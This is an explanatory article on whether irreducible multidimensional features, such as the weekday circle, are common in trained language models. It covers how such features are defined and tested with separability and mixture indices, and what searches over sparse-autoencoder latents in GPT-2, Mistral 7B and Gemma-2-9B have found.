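# How common irreducible multidimensional features are in trained language models

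## What is an irreducible multidimensional feature, and what would it mean for them to be common?

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, which each layer revises. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the text activations encode, such as whether a word is French or whether a passage concerns a court case. They call these encoded properties features. Much of their work assumes that each feature has one direction in the space, so its value is a single number. An irreducible multidimensional feature breaks this assumption because its value takes two or more numbers to describe, and no change of axes splits it into simpler features.

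The standard example is the day of the week, which some models represent as a circle in a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave the idea its current definition in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and found circles for weekdays, months and years in GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They could not explain why they found so few interpretable cases. Perhaps their method missed some, most such features have more than two dimensions, or there are not many.

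### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The idea that each feature has one direction goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though royalty and gender each had a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote a whole activation as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the fixed direction of one feature and each x is the strength of that feature on the current input. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store concepts this way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers some. They see good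 evidence for the weak version and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs more features than that. Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can store more by training a tiny one to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was mostly absent, it stored extra features at other angles, which is called superposition. One feature switching on then looks like its neighbours switching on slightly, but features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other. Superposition can fit many more features into high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions that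 are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds an exponential count even for features that a linear readout must be able to recover, as long as few are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things, the usual evidence for it, can arise without it.

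If features outnumber dimensions, finding them takes a special tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

from a large dictionary of directions d, with a constant offset b. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so only a few terms differ from zero for any one token. Each unit of the autoencoder is a latent, with an activation strength f and a decoder direction d. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took a layer of 512 neurons from a small model and decomposed its activations into 4,096 latents, many of them far easier to interpret than the neurons. Papers often call the latents themselves "features". That usage is awkward here, since it is an open question whether one latent holds one whole feature.

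Principal component analysis is older and simpler. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It never returns more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot undo superposition, but it shows the shape of a small, well-chosen set of activations. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), for example, activations for different depths of nested brackets had more than 90% of their variance along the first component at middle and late layers, while those for levels of indentation in code needed two or three components to reach the same share.

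### Two superposition hypotheses

Engels and colleagues restated the superposition hypothesis to allow for features like the weekday circle. In the table, t is the input and d is the activation's dimension.

| | One-dimensional hypothesis | Multidimensional hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| An activation is a sum of | many more than d sparse one-dimensional features | many more than d sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features |
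| Formula | x(t) = v₁f₁(t) + v₂f₂(t) + … | x(t) = V₁f₁(t) + V₂f₂(t) + … |
| The value f(t) is | one number | a short list of numbers |
| The feature occupies | the direction of the vector v | the subspace that the columns of the matrix V span |
| Any two features have | nearly orthogonal directions | nearly orthogonal subspaces |

Two subspaces are "nearly orthogonal" if the dot product of any unit vector from one with any unit vector from the other has absolute value at most δ, for some small δ.

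The multidimensional hypothesis is the stricter of the two. We can rewrite a feature that fills a plane as two one-dimensional features, one per axis, so a model that satisfies the multidimensional hypothesis also satisfies the one-dimensional hypothesis. Under the one-dimensional hypothesis, the weekday circle would appear as a cosine feature and a sine feature that are always active together and whose squares have a constant sum. That hypothesis allows such a pair but doesn't explain it, whereas the multidimensional hypothesis treats the pair as a single two-dimensional feature.

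*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) writes the hypothesis's condition as dᵢ ≥ 1, where dᵢ is the dimension of feature i. A model in which every dᵢ equals one would satisfy this condition, so the hypothesis does not imply that many features have more than one dimension. How common multidimensional features are depends on the distribution of the dᵢ, which the hypothesis does not specify.

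There is a weak theoretical reason to expect features to have few dimensions. Engels and colleagues proved that a model can fit exponentially many subspaces into its activations, but the exponent in their lower bound is inversely proportional to the square of the dimension, so going from lines to planes cuts it to a quarter. If the true number is close to that bound, training should favor features with as few dimensions as possible. However, their best upper bound is exponentially higher, and the calculation assumes that all features have as many dimensions as the largest one.

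### When a feature is reducible

Any two unrelated features form a two-dimensional cloud when plotted against each other, so a definition of a multidimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. Engels and colleagues do this by ruling out features that are reducible.

For them a feature is a function f that assigns a list of numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs, and the feature is active on that subset. Since some inputs are more frequent than others, the values of f have a probability distribution. The feature is reducible if one can rotate the axes and shift the origin so that the coordinates fall into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

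- The feature is *separable*: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The two groups are statistically independent, so knowing a tells one nothing about b.
- The feature is a *mixture*: p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b), with w strictly between 0 and 1. For a share w of the inputs, b is exactly zero and only a varies. The remaining inputs lie in a region that does not overlap with these.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

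Breed of dog is their example of a mixture. Suppose the model gives each breed its own axis, with poodles at (1, 0, 0), beagles at (0, 1, 0) and boxers at (0, 0, 1). The poodle coordinate is zero for every other breed, and the same holds for the other two coordinates. The apparent three-dimensional feature therefore splits into three one-dimensional features, "is a poodle", "is a beagle" and "is a boxer", which never occur together.

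Latitude and longitude illustrate separability. A place name activates both at once, so the pair is not a mixture, but a place's latitude is of little use in predicting its longitude. In real text this independence can only be rough, because the places people write about cluster on a few continents. Engels and colleagues would count latitude and longitude as two features that often occur together.

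A circle cannot be reduced in either way. Its points have coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), and fixing the first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second, so the coordinates depend on each other. Rotating the axes does not remove this dependence, because the rotated circle is the same circle. A line meets a circle at most twice, so no line contains a sizeable share of the points.

In real activations, the weekdays form seven clumps near the corners of a heptagon. If all days are equally frequent, a line through two corners contains two sevenths of the points, so the formula, taken literally, would classify the weekdays as a mixture. They then differ from the seven dog breeds only in degree, since the poodle coordinate is zero for six sevenths of the dogs. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real features rarely meet the strict conditions, and they use two numerical scores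 when they test activations.

The definition is also purely statistical. It depends only on how a feature's values are distributed over a body of text, not on how the model uses them. Any feature whose values are normally distributed counts as separable, even if later layers use its two coordinates jointly, because a rotation can always make the coordinates independent. Changing the text could also make a reducible feature irreducible without any change to the model. Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition based on whether one can split a subspace in two without changing the model's answers on a task. They set it aside because it requires choosing the task in advance, which rules out an open-ended search.

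### Linear features and curved shapes

A multidimensional feature does not refute the linear representation hypothesis if "linear" is meant in the mathematical sense, which requires only that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, acknowledged that the earlier definition had conflated this kind of linearity with the separate claim that features are one-dimensional.

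A circular feature can meet both conditions for linearity, addition and scaling. Its plane adds to other features just as a single direction does. Scaling turns each point on the circle into a ray from zero, and the rays together form a cone. Engels and colleagues saw roughly this in the weekday activations, where the first principal component tracked intensity and the circle appeared in the second and third. They agree that their features are linear in this sense. Each ray has one fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday", so a simple linear detector for Tuesday should work whether or not the weekdays form a circle. The many successful single-direction detectors are therefore weak evidence against multidimensional features. Olah thinks mathematical linearity is the property that most interpretability work depends on, and he expects that work to need little change to accommodate multidimensional features.

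The word "dimension" has two meanings here. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because a single number, the angle, specifies a point on it. Its ambient dimension is two, because the smallest flat space that contains it is a plane. Reducibility concerns the ambient dimension, so the weekday circle counts as a two-dimensional feature although the curve itself is one-dimensional. Researchers call such curved shapes manifolds, a name that is "partly convention" and "partly hope" according to Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They found that one model arranges colours on a bowl-shaped surface along which hue and lightness vary. That surface has two intrinsic dimensions and three ambient ones.

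A feature's ambient dimension is hard to determine from real data. For example, bracket depth traces a curve, but over 90% of its variance lies along one line. One could call it a one-dimensional feature with some noise or a curved feature in several dimensions. Anthropic's note warns against dismissing the remaining variance, because a model may bend a curve into extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values apart. The number of features that count as multidimensional can therefore depend on where a researcher sets the cut-off for variance.

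### Common as a share of what?

"Common" implies a fraction, and researchers have not agreed on what to divide by.

The most literal denominator is the total number of features, which nobody knows. Olah reported in the same 2024 updates that an autoencoder with 13 million latents had found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Anthropic's model Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there. He guessed from this that at least a hundred times as many features remained. A few dozen circles would be a negligible share of a total that large. Counting latents does not help much, because one multidimensional feature can take up many latents. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) counts the units of a more flexible autoencoder and measures how much of each unit's variance its top one, three or five dimensions capture. One histogram in the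 paper supports both its description of much of the structure as one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes, and its heading, which calls multidimensional geometry prevalent.

Irreducible multidimensional features can be rare as a share of all features but common as measured by the share of tokens on which they are active. Suppose a model has a million features, and ten of them are irreducible and multidimensional. Those ten are only one in a hundred thousand features, but if one of them tracks position in the current line of text, it is active on nearly every token. A third measure, the share of activation variance, weighs features by size, so one large feature could outweigh thousands of small ones, whether or not later layers use it.

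Commonness can also be measured as the share of human concepts that a model stores as irreducible multidimensional features. That share depends on which concepts are counted. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous based on concepts such as age, temperature and colour, which they chose because the values vary smoothly. Surnames or programming languages might well give a different result.

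The remaining candidate is the share of a model's behaviours that depend on such a feature. Engels and colleagues intervened on the weekday circle in two models larger than GPT-2 and changed the models' answers to questions like which day falls two days after Monday. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of 49 such questions right, so the presence of a multidimensional feature doesn't show that the model uses it. This share is probably the most important one for explaining what a model does, but it is also the hardest to measure because there is no agreed list of behaviours to divide by.

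### Single latents as units

Researchers label latents one at a time, monitor a model by watching individual latents, and steer it by raising or lowering a single latent. These methods work best if each latent corresponds to a complete variable of the model.

For an irreducible feature it generally will not. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for nearly every point on it. The sparsity penalty discourages that, so training tends to produce many latents that each cover a short stretch of the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that if only one latent may be active at a time and the feature's values fill at least an arc, the number of latents needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the permitted error. In Mistral 7B, they identified 77 latents that respond to names of months, and the 12 largest contributors supplied only 28% of the set's activation.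 Their own autoencoder, whose units are subspaces, had 8 corresponding units, one of which contained the months as a complete ring in calendar order.

Anyone who inspected only one of the 77 would see a detector for a month or two, without seeing the calendar it belongs to. Steering has a similar problem, according to Bhalla and colleagues, because changing one latent moves the activation off the curve instead of along it. These problems don't make a description in terms of latents false. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model tracks its position in a line of text, notes that discrete latents and a continuous manifold can sometimes describe the same mechanism equally well, but that the extra pieces make the latent description harder to interpret. Researchers can regroup the latents by hand if few behaviours run through irreducible features. If many do, a catalogue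 of latents mostly lists fragments, and its length is a poor guide to how many variables the model has.

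## How is a candidate tested for irreducibility?

Noise and limited data keep real activations from meeting the two conditions for reducibility exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close a feature comes to each. The separability index measures how far the parts of a feature are from being independent. The ε-mixture index measures how much of the feature collapses onto a lower-dimensional part. An irreducible feature should score high on the separability index and low on the ε-mixture index.

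### The separability index

The separability index uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a reveals about b:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

It is zero if a and b are independent and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The index is the smallest mutual information over all rotations of the axes and all ways of dividing the rotated coordinates into two groups:

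S(f) = min I(a; b)

Taking the minimum over rotations matters because coordinates can depend on each other simply because of where the axes are placed. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian has density proportional to exp(−½ xᵀC⁻¹x), where C is the covariance matrix. C is symmetric, so it has two perpendicular eigenvectors. If we rotate the axes onto them, the exponent becomes −a²/2σ₁² − b²/2σ₂², and the density is a function of a times a function of b. The rotated coordinates are therefore independent, so S = 0. If the original coordinates had equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, their mutual information would be 0.74 bits, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would reduce it to zero.

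In a plane, one angle fixes the rotation, so Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles. They centre the points, scale them to an average variance of one per axis, and clip them to a square from −3 to 3 on each axis. They then divide the square into a 40 by 40 grid and use the share of points in each cell as estimates of the probabilities in the formula. The score is the lowest result over all the angles.

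### The ε-mixture index

The second score is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band:

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

In a plane, the direction v and the offset c define a line, and v·f + c is proportional to the distance of a point f from that line. A point is inside the band if its distance is less than ε times the root-mean-square distance of all the points. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. They use gradient descent to search for the band that contains the most points. Gradient descent requires a smooth objective, so they blur the band's edges and sharpen them gradually over 10,000 steps. The search can settle on a band that contains more points than similar bands but not the most overall. The score is then too low, which makes the feature look more irreducible than it is.

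For simple shapes, the index can be calculated by hand. One example is a set of points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with a vertical band centred at horizontal position m. The mean square of the horizontal coordinate is ½, so the band's half-width is h = 0.1 √(½ + m²). A band through the centre has h = 0.071 and contains only 4.5% of the points, because the circle crosses it steeply. A band near the rim contains more points because the circle runs almost parallel to it there. The fullest band has its outer edge exactly at the rim, where m + h = 1, which gives m = 0.887 and h = 0.113. This band starts at 0.773 and contains every point within 39 degrees of the horizontal axis, which is 79 of the circle's 360 degrees, or a share of 0.22.

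Seven equally frequent points at the corners of a heptagon score 2/7 because the band can cover two corners but not three. Covering three would require a band at least 0.38 wide, and even at the rim the band is only 0.23 wide.

Seven one-hot vectors, each on its own axis like the dog breeds, score 6/7. If v points along one axis, the other six vectors fall inside the band. No band can hold all seven, because the distances cannot all be less than a tenth of their own root-mean-square.

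The table extends these calculations to a few other shapes, with all points equally frequent.

| Shape | Separability index (bits) | ε-mixture index at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud in a plane | 0 | 0.08 |
| Continuous circle | infinite | 0.22 |
| Twelve corners of a regular dodecagon | 1.58 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Seven corners of a regular heptagon | 1.95 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Four corners of a square | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
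| Seven one-hot vectors | not needed, already a mixture | 6/7 = 0.86 |

Suppose a model placed the four seasons at the corners of a square, in calendar order. One axis would separate winter and spring from summer and autumn, and the other would separate spring and summer from autumn and winter. Because these two distinctions are independent, the definition counts the seasons as two yes-or-no features, although one would naturally call the arrangement a small ring, like the ring of months.

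The choice of ε affects some shapes more than others. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the continuous circle's score to 0.07, but leaves the heptagon's at 2/7 and the one-hot vectors' at 6/7. A narrower band therefore separates continuous curves from clumps more sharply, but doesn't help separate clumps in a ring from clumps on separate axes.

### Scores on synthetic shapes

Engels and colleagues tested both indices on four artificial point clouds. They treated a separability index of at least 0.5 bits as a sign that a feature is probably not separable.

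| Cloud | Separability index | Share in the fullest band | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a line combined with other parts | at least 0.5 bits | 36.21% in the paper's first version, 63.96% in a later one | mixture |
| b | at least 0.5 bits | 17.84% | irreducible |
| c | below 0.5 bits | 7.94% | separable |
| d | below 0.5 bits | 25.90% | separable, and probably also a mixture |

The tests work on clear cases. Cloud c's share is close to the 7.97% expected for a Gaussian, which is separable. Cloud d is less clear because it is labeled irreducible in its panel heading but described in the caption as both separable and a likely mixture.

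These readings also imply a cutoff for the mixture index between 18% and 26%. Perfect versions of the shapes of interest score in or near that range, with 22% for a circle and 29% for a heptagon, which is more than cloud d. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 scores 47.5% in the plane that shows its circle, with a separability index of 0.95 bits. Its mixture score is higher than the heptagon's, perhaps because some days are more frequent than others and because weak activations crowd toward one point. A cutoff taken from the synthetic clouds would therefore reject the weekday cluster, the standard example of an irreducible feature.

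### Planes in place of whole features

The definition covers features of any dimension, but the calculations above are for planes. To score a cluster of latents, Engels and colleagues rebuild the activations from that cluster alone and find their principal components. They then compute both indices in the planes spanned by components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and average the results. They describe this as a tractable approximation to the definition.

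Averaging over the four planes gives a low score to a cluster whose circle appears in only one of them. If that plane scored 0.95 bits and the other three scored zero, the cluster would score 0.24 bits. A circle in components 2 and 4 would not appear whole in any of the four planes.

The test can completely miss a feature that needs three dimensions. For example, a box with three different side lengths could be cut into eight equal blocks, with points spread evenly through four blocks, no two of which share a face. Viewed straight along any axis of the box, the points evenly fill a rectangle, so each plane of principal components has a separability index of zero. Yet any two coordinates determine which half of the box the third one lies in, and no rotation makes the parts independent. Because the planes don't show this three-way dependence, the feature would pass as separable.

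Projecting a feature onto a plane can also make it look irreducible when it is reducible. Seven equally frequent one-hot vectors vary by the same amount in every direction of the six-dimensional space they span, so principal component analysis could return any set of orthogonal axes in that space. In some of the resulting planes, the vectors form a regular heptagon. The mixture index is 2/7 in such a plane but 6/7 for the full set of vectors.

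Dalili and Mahdavi assume irreducibility instead of testing for it, so they are not limited to planes. Their proofs require "local richness", which means that among values of equal strength, a feature fills at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. This condition is not equivalent to the definition by Engels and colleagues, because it does not require a feature's coordinates to depend on each other. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian satisfies local richness because it points in every direction of its plane, but it is also separable and therefore reducible under their definition, so a count based on one notion would not carry over to the other.

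### Bins and sample size

The true mutual information between the coordinates of a perfect circle is infinite, because each extra digit of the first coordinate gives another digit of the second, without limit, apart from the choice between the upper and lower half. A score is finite only because of the bins or noise. On the 40 by 40 grid described above, a noiseless circle scores about 2.5 bits. This score grows as the grid gets finer, eventually by one bit each time the bin width halves. The size of a high score is therefore hard to interpret, though scores on the same grid can still be compared.

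Coarse bins create the opposite problem for flat shapes. The scaling step sets the total variance but does not equalise the axes. If the second axis has 1% of the variance, its standard deviation is 0.14, slightly less than the width of one bin. Most of a shallow curve would then fall into one or two rows of the grid, so its bend would hardly affect the index.

The number of points also matters. Estimates of mutual information are usually too high, as *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) notes. With few points per cell, chance leaves some cells too full and others empty, and this unevenness counts as dependence in the formula. Even independent variables may then appear correlated, according to *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019). *Estimation of time-delayed mutual information and bias*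 (2011) explains that a grid too fine for the sample makes the error much worse because so many cells are empty.

According to *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026), the estimate is too high, to first order, by (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n nats for r rows, s columns and n points (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a cloud can reach every cell of a 40 by 40 grid, the excess is 1,521/2n nats, or about 1.1 bits for 1,000 points and 0.11 bits for 10,000. The cloud would need roughly 2,200 points before the expected error fell below the half bit that Engels and colleagues use as a guide. These figures are rough because the formula is meant for large samples and the error is smaller for a cloud that seldom reaches the outer cells. Taking the lowest of 1,000 noisy estimates also lowers the score somewhat.

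The error is far smaller for a clean circle, which passes through only about 76 of the 1,600 cells. The same derivation then gives an excess of about 0.03 bits at 1,000 points. So small samples mostly raise the scores of shapeless clouds, which the test is supposed to reject. A cluster that is rarely active could rank high for this reason alone.

The formula from Engels and colleagues does not correct for this. Subtracting the expected excess would not fully solve the problem. In a simulation in *Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables* (2014), the true value was 0.1784. A 15 by 15 histogram gave 0.1854 on average with 1,000 points, but 0.3165 with 300, even with a standard correction of this kind. An earlier version of that work, *Consistent distribution-free tests of association between univariate random variables* (2013), showed that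 an average over many histograms converges on the true value if the number of bins per axis grows with the sample size, but more slowly than its square root. By that guide, 40 bins per axis need far more than 1,600 points.

### Where to draw the line

If any dependence at all rules out separability, the definition would seem to make a great many pairs of features irreducible almost automatically. Two properties that occur together in natural text are usually at least slightly dependent, as latitude and longitude are.

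This objection is only partly right, because an irreducible pair must also not be a mixture. Suppose two unrelated features are each active on 1% of tokens. Among the tokens where at least one is active, both are active only about 0.5% of the time. Nearly all the points lie on one axis or the other, so the pair is a mixture even if the two features are slightly dependent. The objection therefore applies mainly to features that nearly always occur together, as latitude and longitude do.

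The strict mixture condition requires a coordinate to be exactly zero. In raw activations, noise and interference from other features prevent this, so hardly anything is strictly a mixture. In activations rebuilt from a cluster of latents, however, each point with only one active latent lies exactly on that latent's line. If this happens for any fixed share of tokens, even a weekday circle is strictly a mixture. Under the strict condition, nearly all features would therefore count as irreducible in raw activations and hardly any in rebuilt ones, so a useful test has to allow for degrees of mixture.

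When irreducibility is a matter of degree, a test needs a cutoff, and the result can depend on the estimator as much as on the data. For example, *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) estimated the mutual information between groups of acoustic measurements, such as those related to emotion and those related to illness. The estimates were below 0.15 nats (0.22 bits), and the paper treats the groups as nearly independent. It cites earlier studies that reported 0.69 to 1.96 nats (about 1.0 to 2.8 bits) and suggests that their estimators were biased or unstable. The new estimates would fall below a cutoff of half a bit, and all the older ones would fall above it.

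The known circles in GPT-2 score near the top, but other clusters rank above and between them, so there is no obvious gap at which to set a cutoff, which makes the choice of cutoff matter more. The ranking also depends on how the two indices are combined. Engels and colleagues multiply S by 1 − M_ε. When they instead ranked each cluster by the worse of its ranks on the two indices, one known circle fell from 28th to 105th out of 1,000.

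The paper acknowledges that its relaxed definitions return a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility. The indices are still useful for deciding which clusters to inspect first. Using them to count irreducible features would require fixing ε, the bin width, the minimum number of points and the cutoffs in advance, then checking how much the total changes when those choices vary.

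## How many have searches over clusters of latents found?

Engels and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 and one layer of Mistral 7B, a larger model from 2023, and found five clear cases: the three GPT-2 circles, and rings for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. Other researchers have since added a few candidates that are harder to classify. All the searches start by grouping the latents of a sparse autoencoder, but they differ in how they group them and in what counts as a find.

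### From latents to plots

When a sparse autoencoder splits a circle among many latents, those for neighbouring stretches have similar decoder directions, so grouping similar latents should put the circle back together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Group the latents whose directions are similar.
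2. Run a large body of text through the model and the autoencoder. For each token, set every latent outside the chosen cluster to zero and rebuild the activation from what remains. Skip tokens on which no latent in the cluster is active.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt activations and plot the points on them.
4. Look for a recognisable shape such as a ring, or compute the separability and mixture indices.

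Rebuilding a token's activation from one cluster removes the rest of the activation, which would otherwise blur the ring. It also removes any part of the feature whose latents are in a different cluster.

Engels and colleagues first tried clustering latents on artificial data. They trained an autoencoder with 64 latents on points that each lay on one of two circles, in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Nearly every working latent lay in one plane or the other, and sorting the latents into two clusters recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy case, because they told the algorithm how many clusters to form and no point combined the two circles.

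### GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

For GPT-2 small, the researchers used an autoencoder with about 25,000 latents that Joseph Bloom had published for layer 7. They sorted the latents into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which links latents by similarity and cuts the resulting network where the links are weak. They then plotted about 500 of the clusters on the first four principal components and inspected the plots. Three showed clear circles, for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. The paper doesn't explain how they picked the 500.

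They also ranked all 1,000 clusters by their combined score on the two indices. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Three clusters picked at random would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, so circles like these clearly tend to score highly. But 25 other clusters also ranked in the top 28, eight of them above the weekdays.

Engels and colleagues say little about what those clusters are. Among the eleven highest-ranked, they identify one for the word "such" and one for "B", without giving their exact ranks. In all of the top clusters, different tokens occupy visibly different places in the plot. In the "such" and "B" clusters, the points also seem to group by the *next* token, in a way that the current token does not explain. Engels and colleagues suggest that these two might hold belief states, which are estimates of which hidden situation the text is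 in. The others could be irreducible features that nobody has interpreted, or they could have scored well by chance, since small samples inflate the score. The search could therefore have found anywhere from three to 28 or more irreducible features in this layer.

Spectral clustering was hard to run on the 65,536 latents of Mistral 7B's autoencoder, so Engels and colleagues used a different method. They linked each latent to the two others most similar to it, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents each. They inspected about 2,000 by eye and found the weekdays and the months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They had trained autoencoders for layers 8, 16 and 24, but the clustering results cover only layer 8. They report no irreducibility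 scores for Mistral 7B.

In the Mistral rings, but not the GPT-2 rings, tokens for the weekend fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January. The weekday cluster is fairly robust to the clustering settings. Changing the number of links per latent made little difference. The similarity threshold mattered more, since a low one merged all the latents into one cluster and a high one left each latent on its own. The weekday cluster still appeared over a broad range in between.

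The model also uses at least one of the search's five finds, the weekday plane. Engels and colleagues took prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the activation within the plane to the position of another day, while setting everything outside the plane to its average. They then took the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the answer implied by the new day, so a negative result means that the model now scores the new answer higher. The average was −2.01 at layer 8, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to such prompts. At layer 6, the plane from the cluster still gave −2.32, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had practically no effect (0.03).

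### Why so few?

Engels and colleagues suggest that they may have found few multidimensional features because they failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, the clustering was weak, some features have more than two dimensions, or such features really are scarce. Many of the 25 unexplained clusters near the top of the GPT-2 ranking could be features they failed to interpret. Real scarcity is hard to support directly, because a search can find nothing either when the features are absent or when the method misses them.

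Measuring how few dimensions each cluster spans might avoid the problem of interpretation. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the latents of published autoencoders for the same two models. For each cluster with more than three latents, they counted the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance among its decoder directions. The median cluster had 2.18 latents per component in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B. They read this as a sign that separate latents share a low-dimensional structure.

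Part of that result comes from the 80% rule itself, though. If the directions in a cluster have nothing in common except their average, their variance spreads equally over all the available components, and the rule gives a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, depending on the size of the cluster. The Mistral figure is not far above this range. A high ratio also doesn't distinguish an irreducible feature from two independent features that lie in the same plane, so it can't be used to count irreducible features.

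### Triangles in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a different shape, one that represents belief states, in Google's 2024 model Gemma-2-9B. The idea comes from small transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. Someone who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each state, and these probabilities make up a belief state. With three states, the probabilities sum to one, so every possible belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Earlier work had found such triangles in the activations of the small transformers. With four states the shape is a tetrahedron, and the general term is a simplex. Barycentric coordinates give a point's position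 as the weights with which it mixes the corners.

Whether a triangle is irreducible depends on where its points lie. If they all sit at the corners, a line through two corners contains two thirds of them, and the feature is a mixture like the breeds of dog. If they fill the triangle evenly, no rotation separates the coordinates and no thin band holds many points, so the feature is irreducible. The evenly filled triangle has a separability index of 0.44 bits and a mixture index of about 0.15. Its combined score, using the formula applied to GPT-2, would be 0.38, which is lower than the 0.50 that the GPT-2 weekdays reach in the plane that shows their ring, even though that ring is rather ragged.

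Levinson used *k*-subspace clustering to group the decoder directions of a 16,384-latent autoencoder for layer 20, once into 512 clusters and once into 768. This method groups directions that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, even if they point far apart within it. For each cluster, Levinson then fitted a small network called AANet to approximate the rebuilt activations as weighted averages of a few corner points. Levinson kept clusters whose error stopped falling sharply at three or more corners, since two corners would only make a line. Thirteen clusters remained, each with between 4 and 26 latents. Eleven looked like triangles and two like tetrahedra.

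In a trial on a small transformer, where each token combined the output of five known hidden processes, the same method found all five. At the best of many settings, the recovered clusters explained between 31% and 89% of the variance in the true belief states.

The main worry in a real model is tiling, where several latents can cover a triangle piece by piece without the positions in between carrying any information. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's coordinates in the triangle predict the next token better than any single latent does. For each cluster, Levinson took the 50 tokens whose predicted probability varied most and fitted linear models to predict each token's log-probability, first from the coordinates and then from each latent alone. A cluster passes if the coordinates beat the best latent consistently across the 50 tokens. The test had two versions, one using points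 near the corners and the other using points in the interior.

Five of the 13 clusters passed at least one version. Each percentage is the share of the 50 tokens for which the coordinates predicted better.

| Cluster | Latents | Tentative reading | Near corners | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 100%, pass | 100%, pass |
| 512_229 | 22 | complexity of syntax | 100%, pass | 58%, pass |
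| 512_471 | 10 | grammatical person and complexity | 0%, fail | 84%, pass |
| 512_504 | 22 | syntactic role | 0%, fail | 100%, pass |
| 768_596 | 6 | grammatical person | 98%, pass | 16%, fail |

The second cluster passes only marginally in the interior, with a p-value of 0.003, while the paper's threshold elsewhere is 0.001. The other clusters have very small p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, but these are weaker evidence than they look. The test gives a value that small whenever the coordinates do better on all 50 tokens, and it treats the tokens as independent although their probabilities come from the same positions in the text.

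The comparison also favors the coordinates, because a position in a triangle takes two numbers and a single latent supplies only one. If a cluster contained two unrelated features that both affect the next token, two numbers would usually predict that token better than one, so a separable cluster could pass the test. Levinson raises a version of this problem for cluster 512_181, whose 26 latents may capture several overlapping distinctions instead of one mixture. Comparing the coordinates with the best *pair* of latents would test more fairly whether the triangle matters.

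For a second test, Levinson tried to steer the model by pushing its activations toward a chosen corner and checking whether the text it then wrote matched that corner's description. Language models wrote the descriptions and judged the text. Eight of the 13 clusters had descriptions that worked well enough to qualify. Only one of the five clusters in the table, 768_596, qualified, so it was the only one to go through both tests. It had the highest steering score, 0.419.

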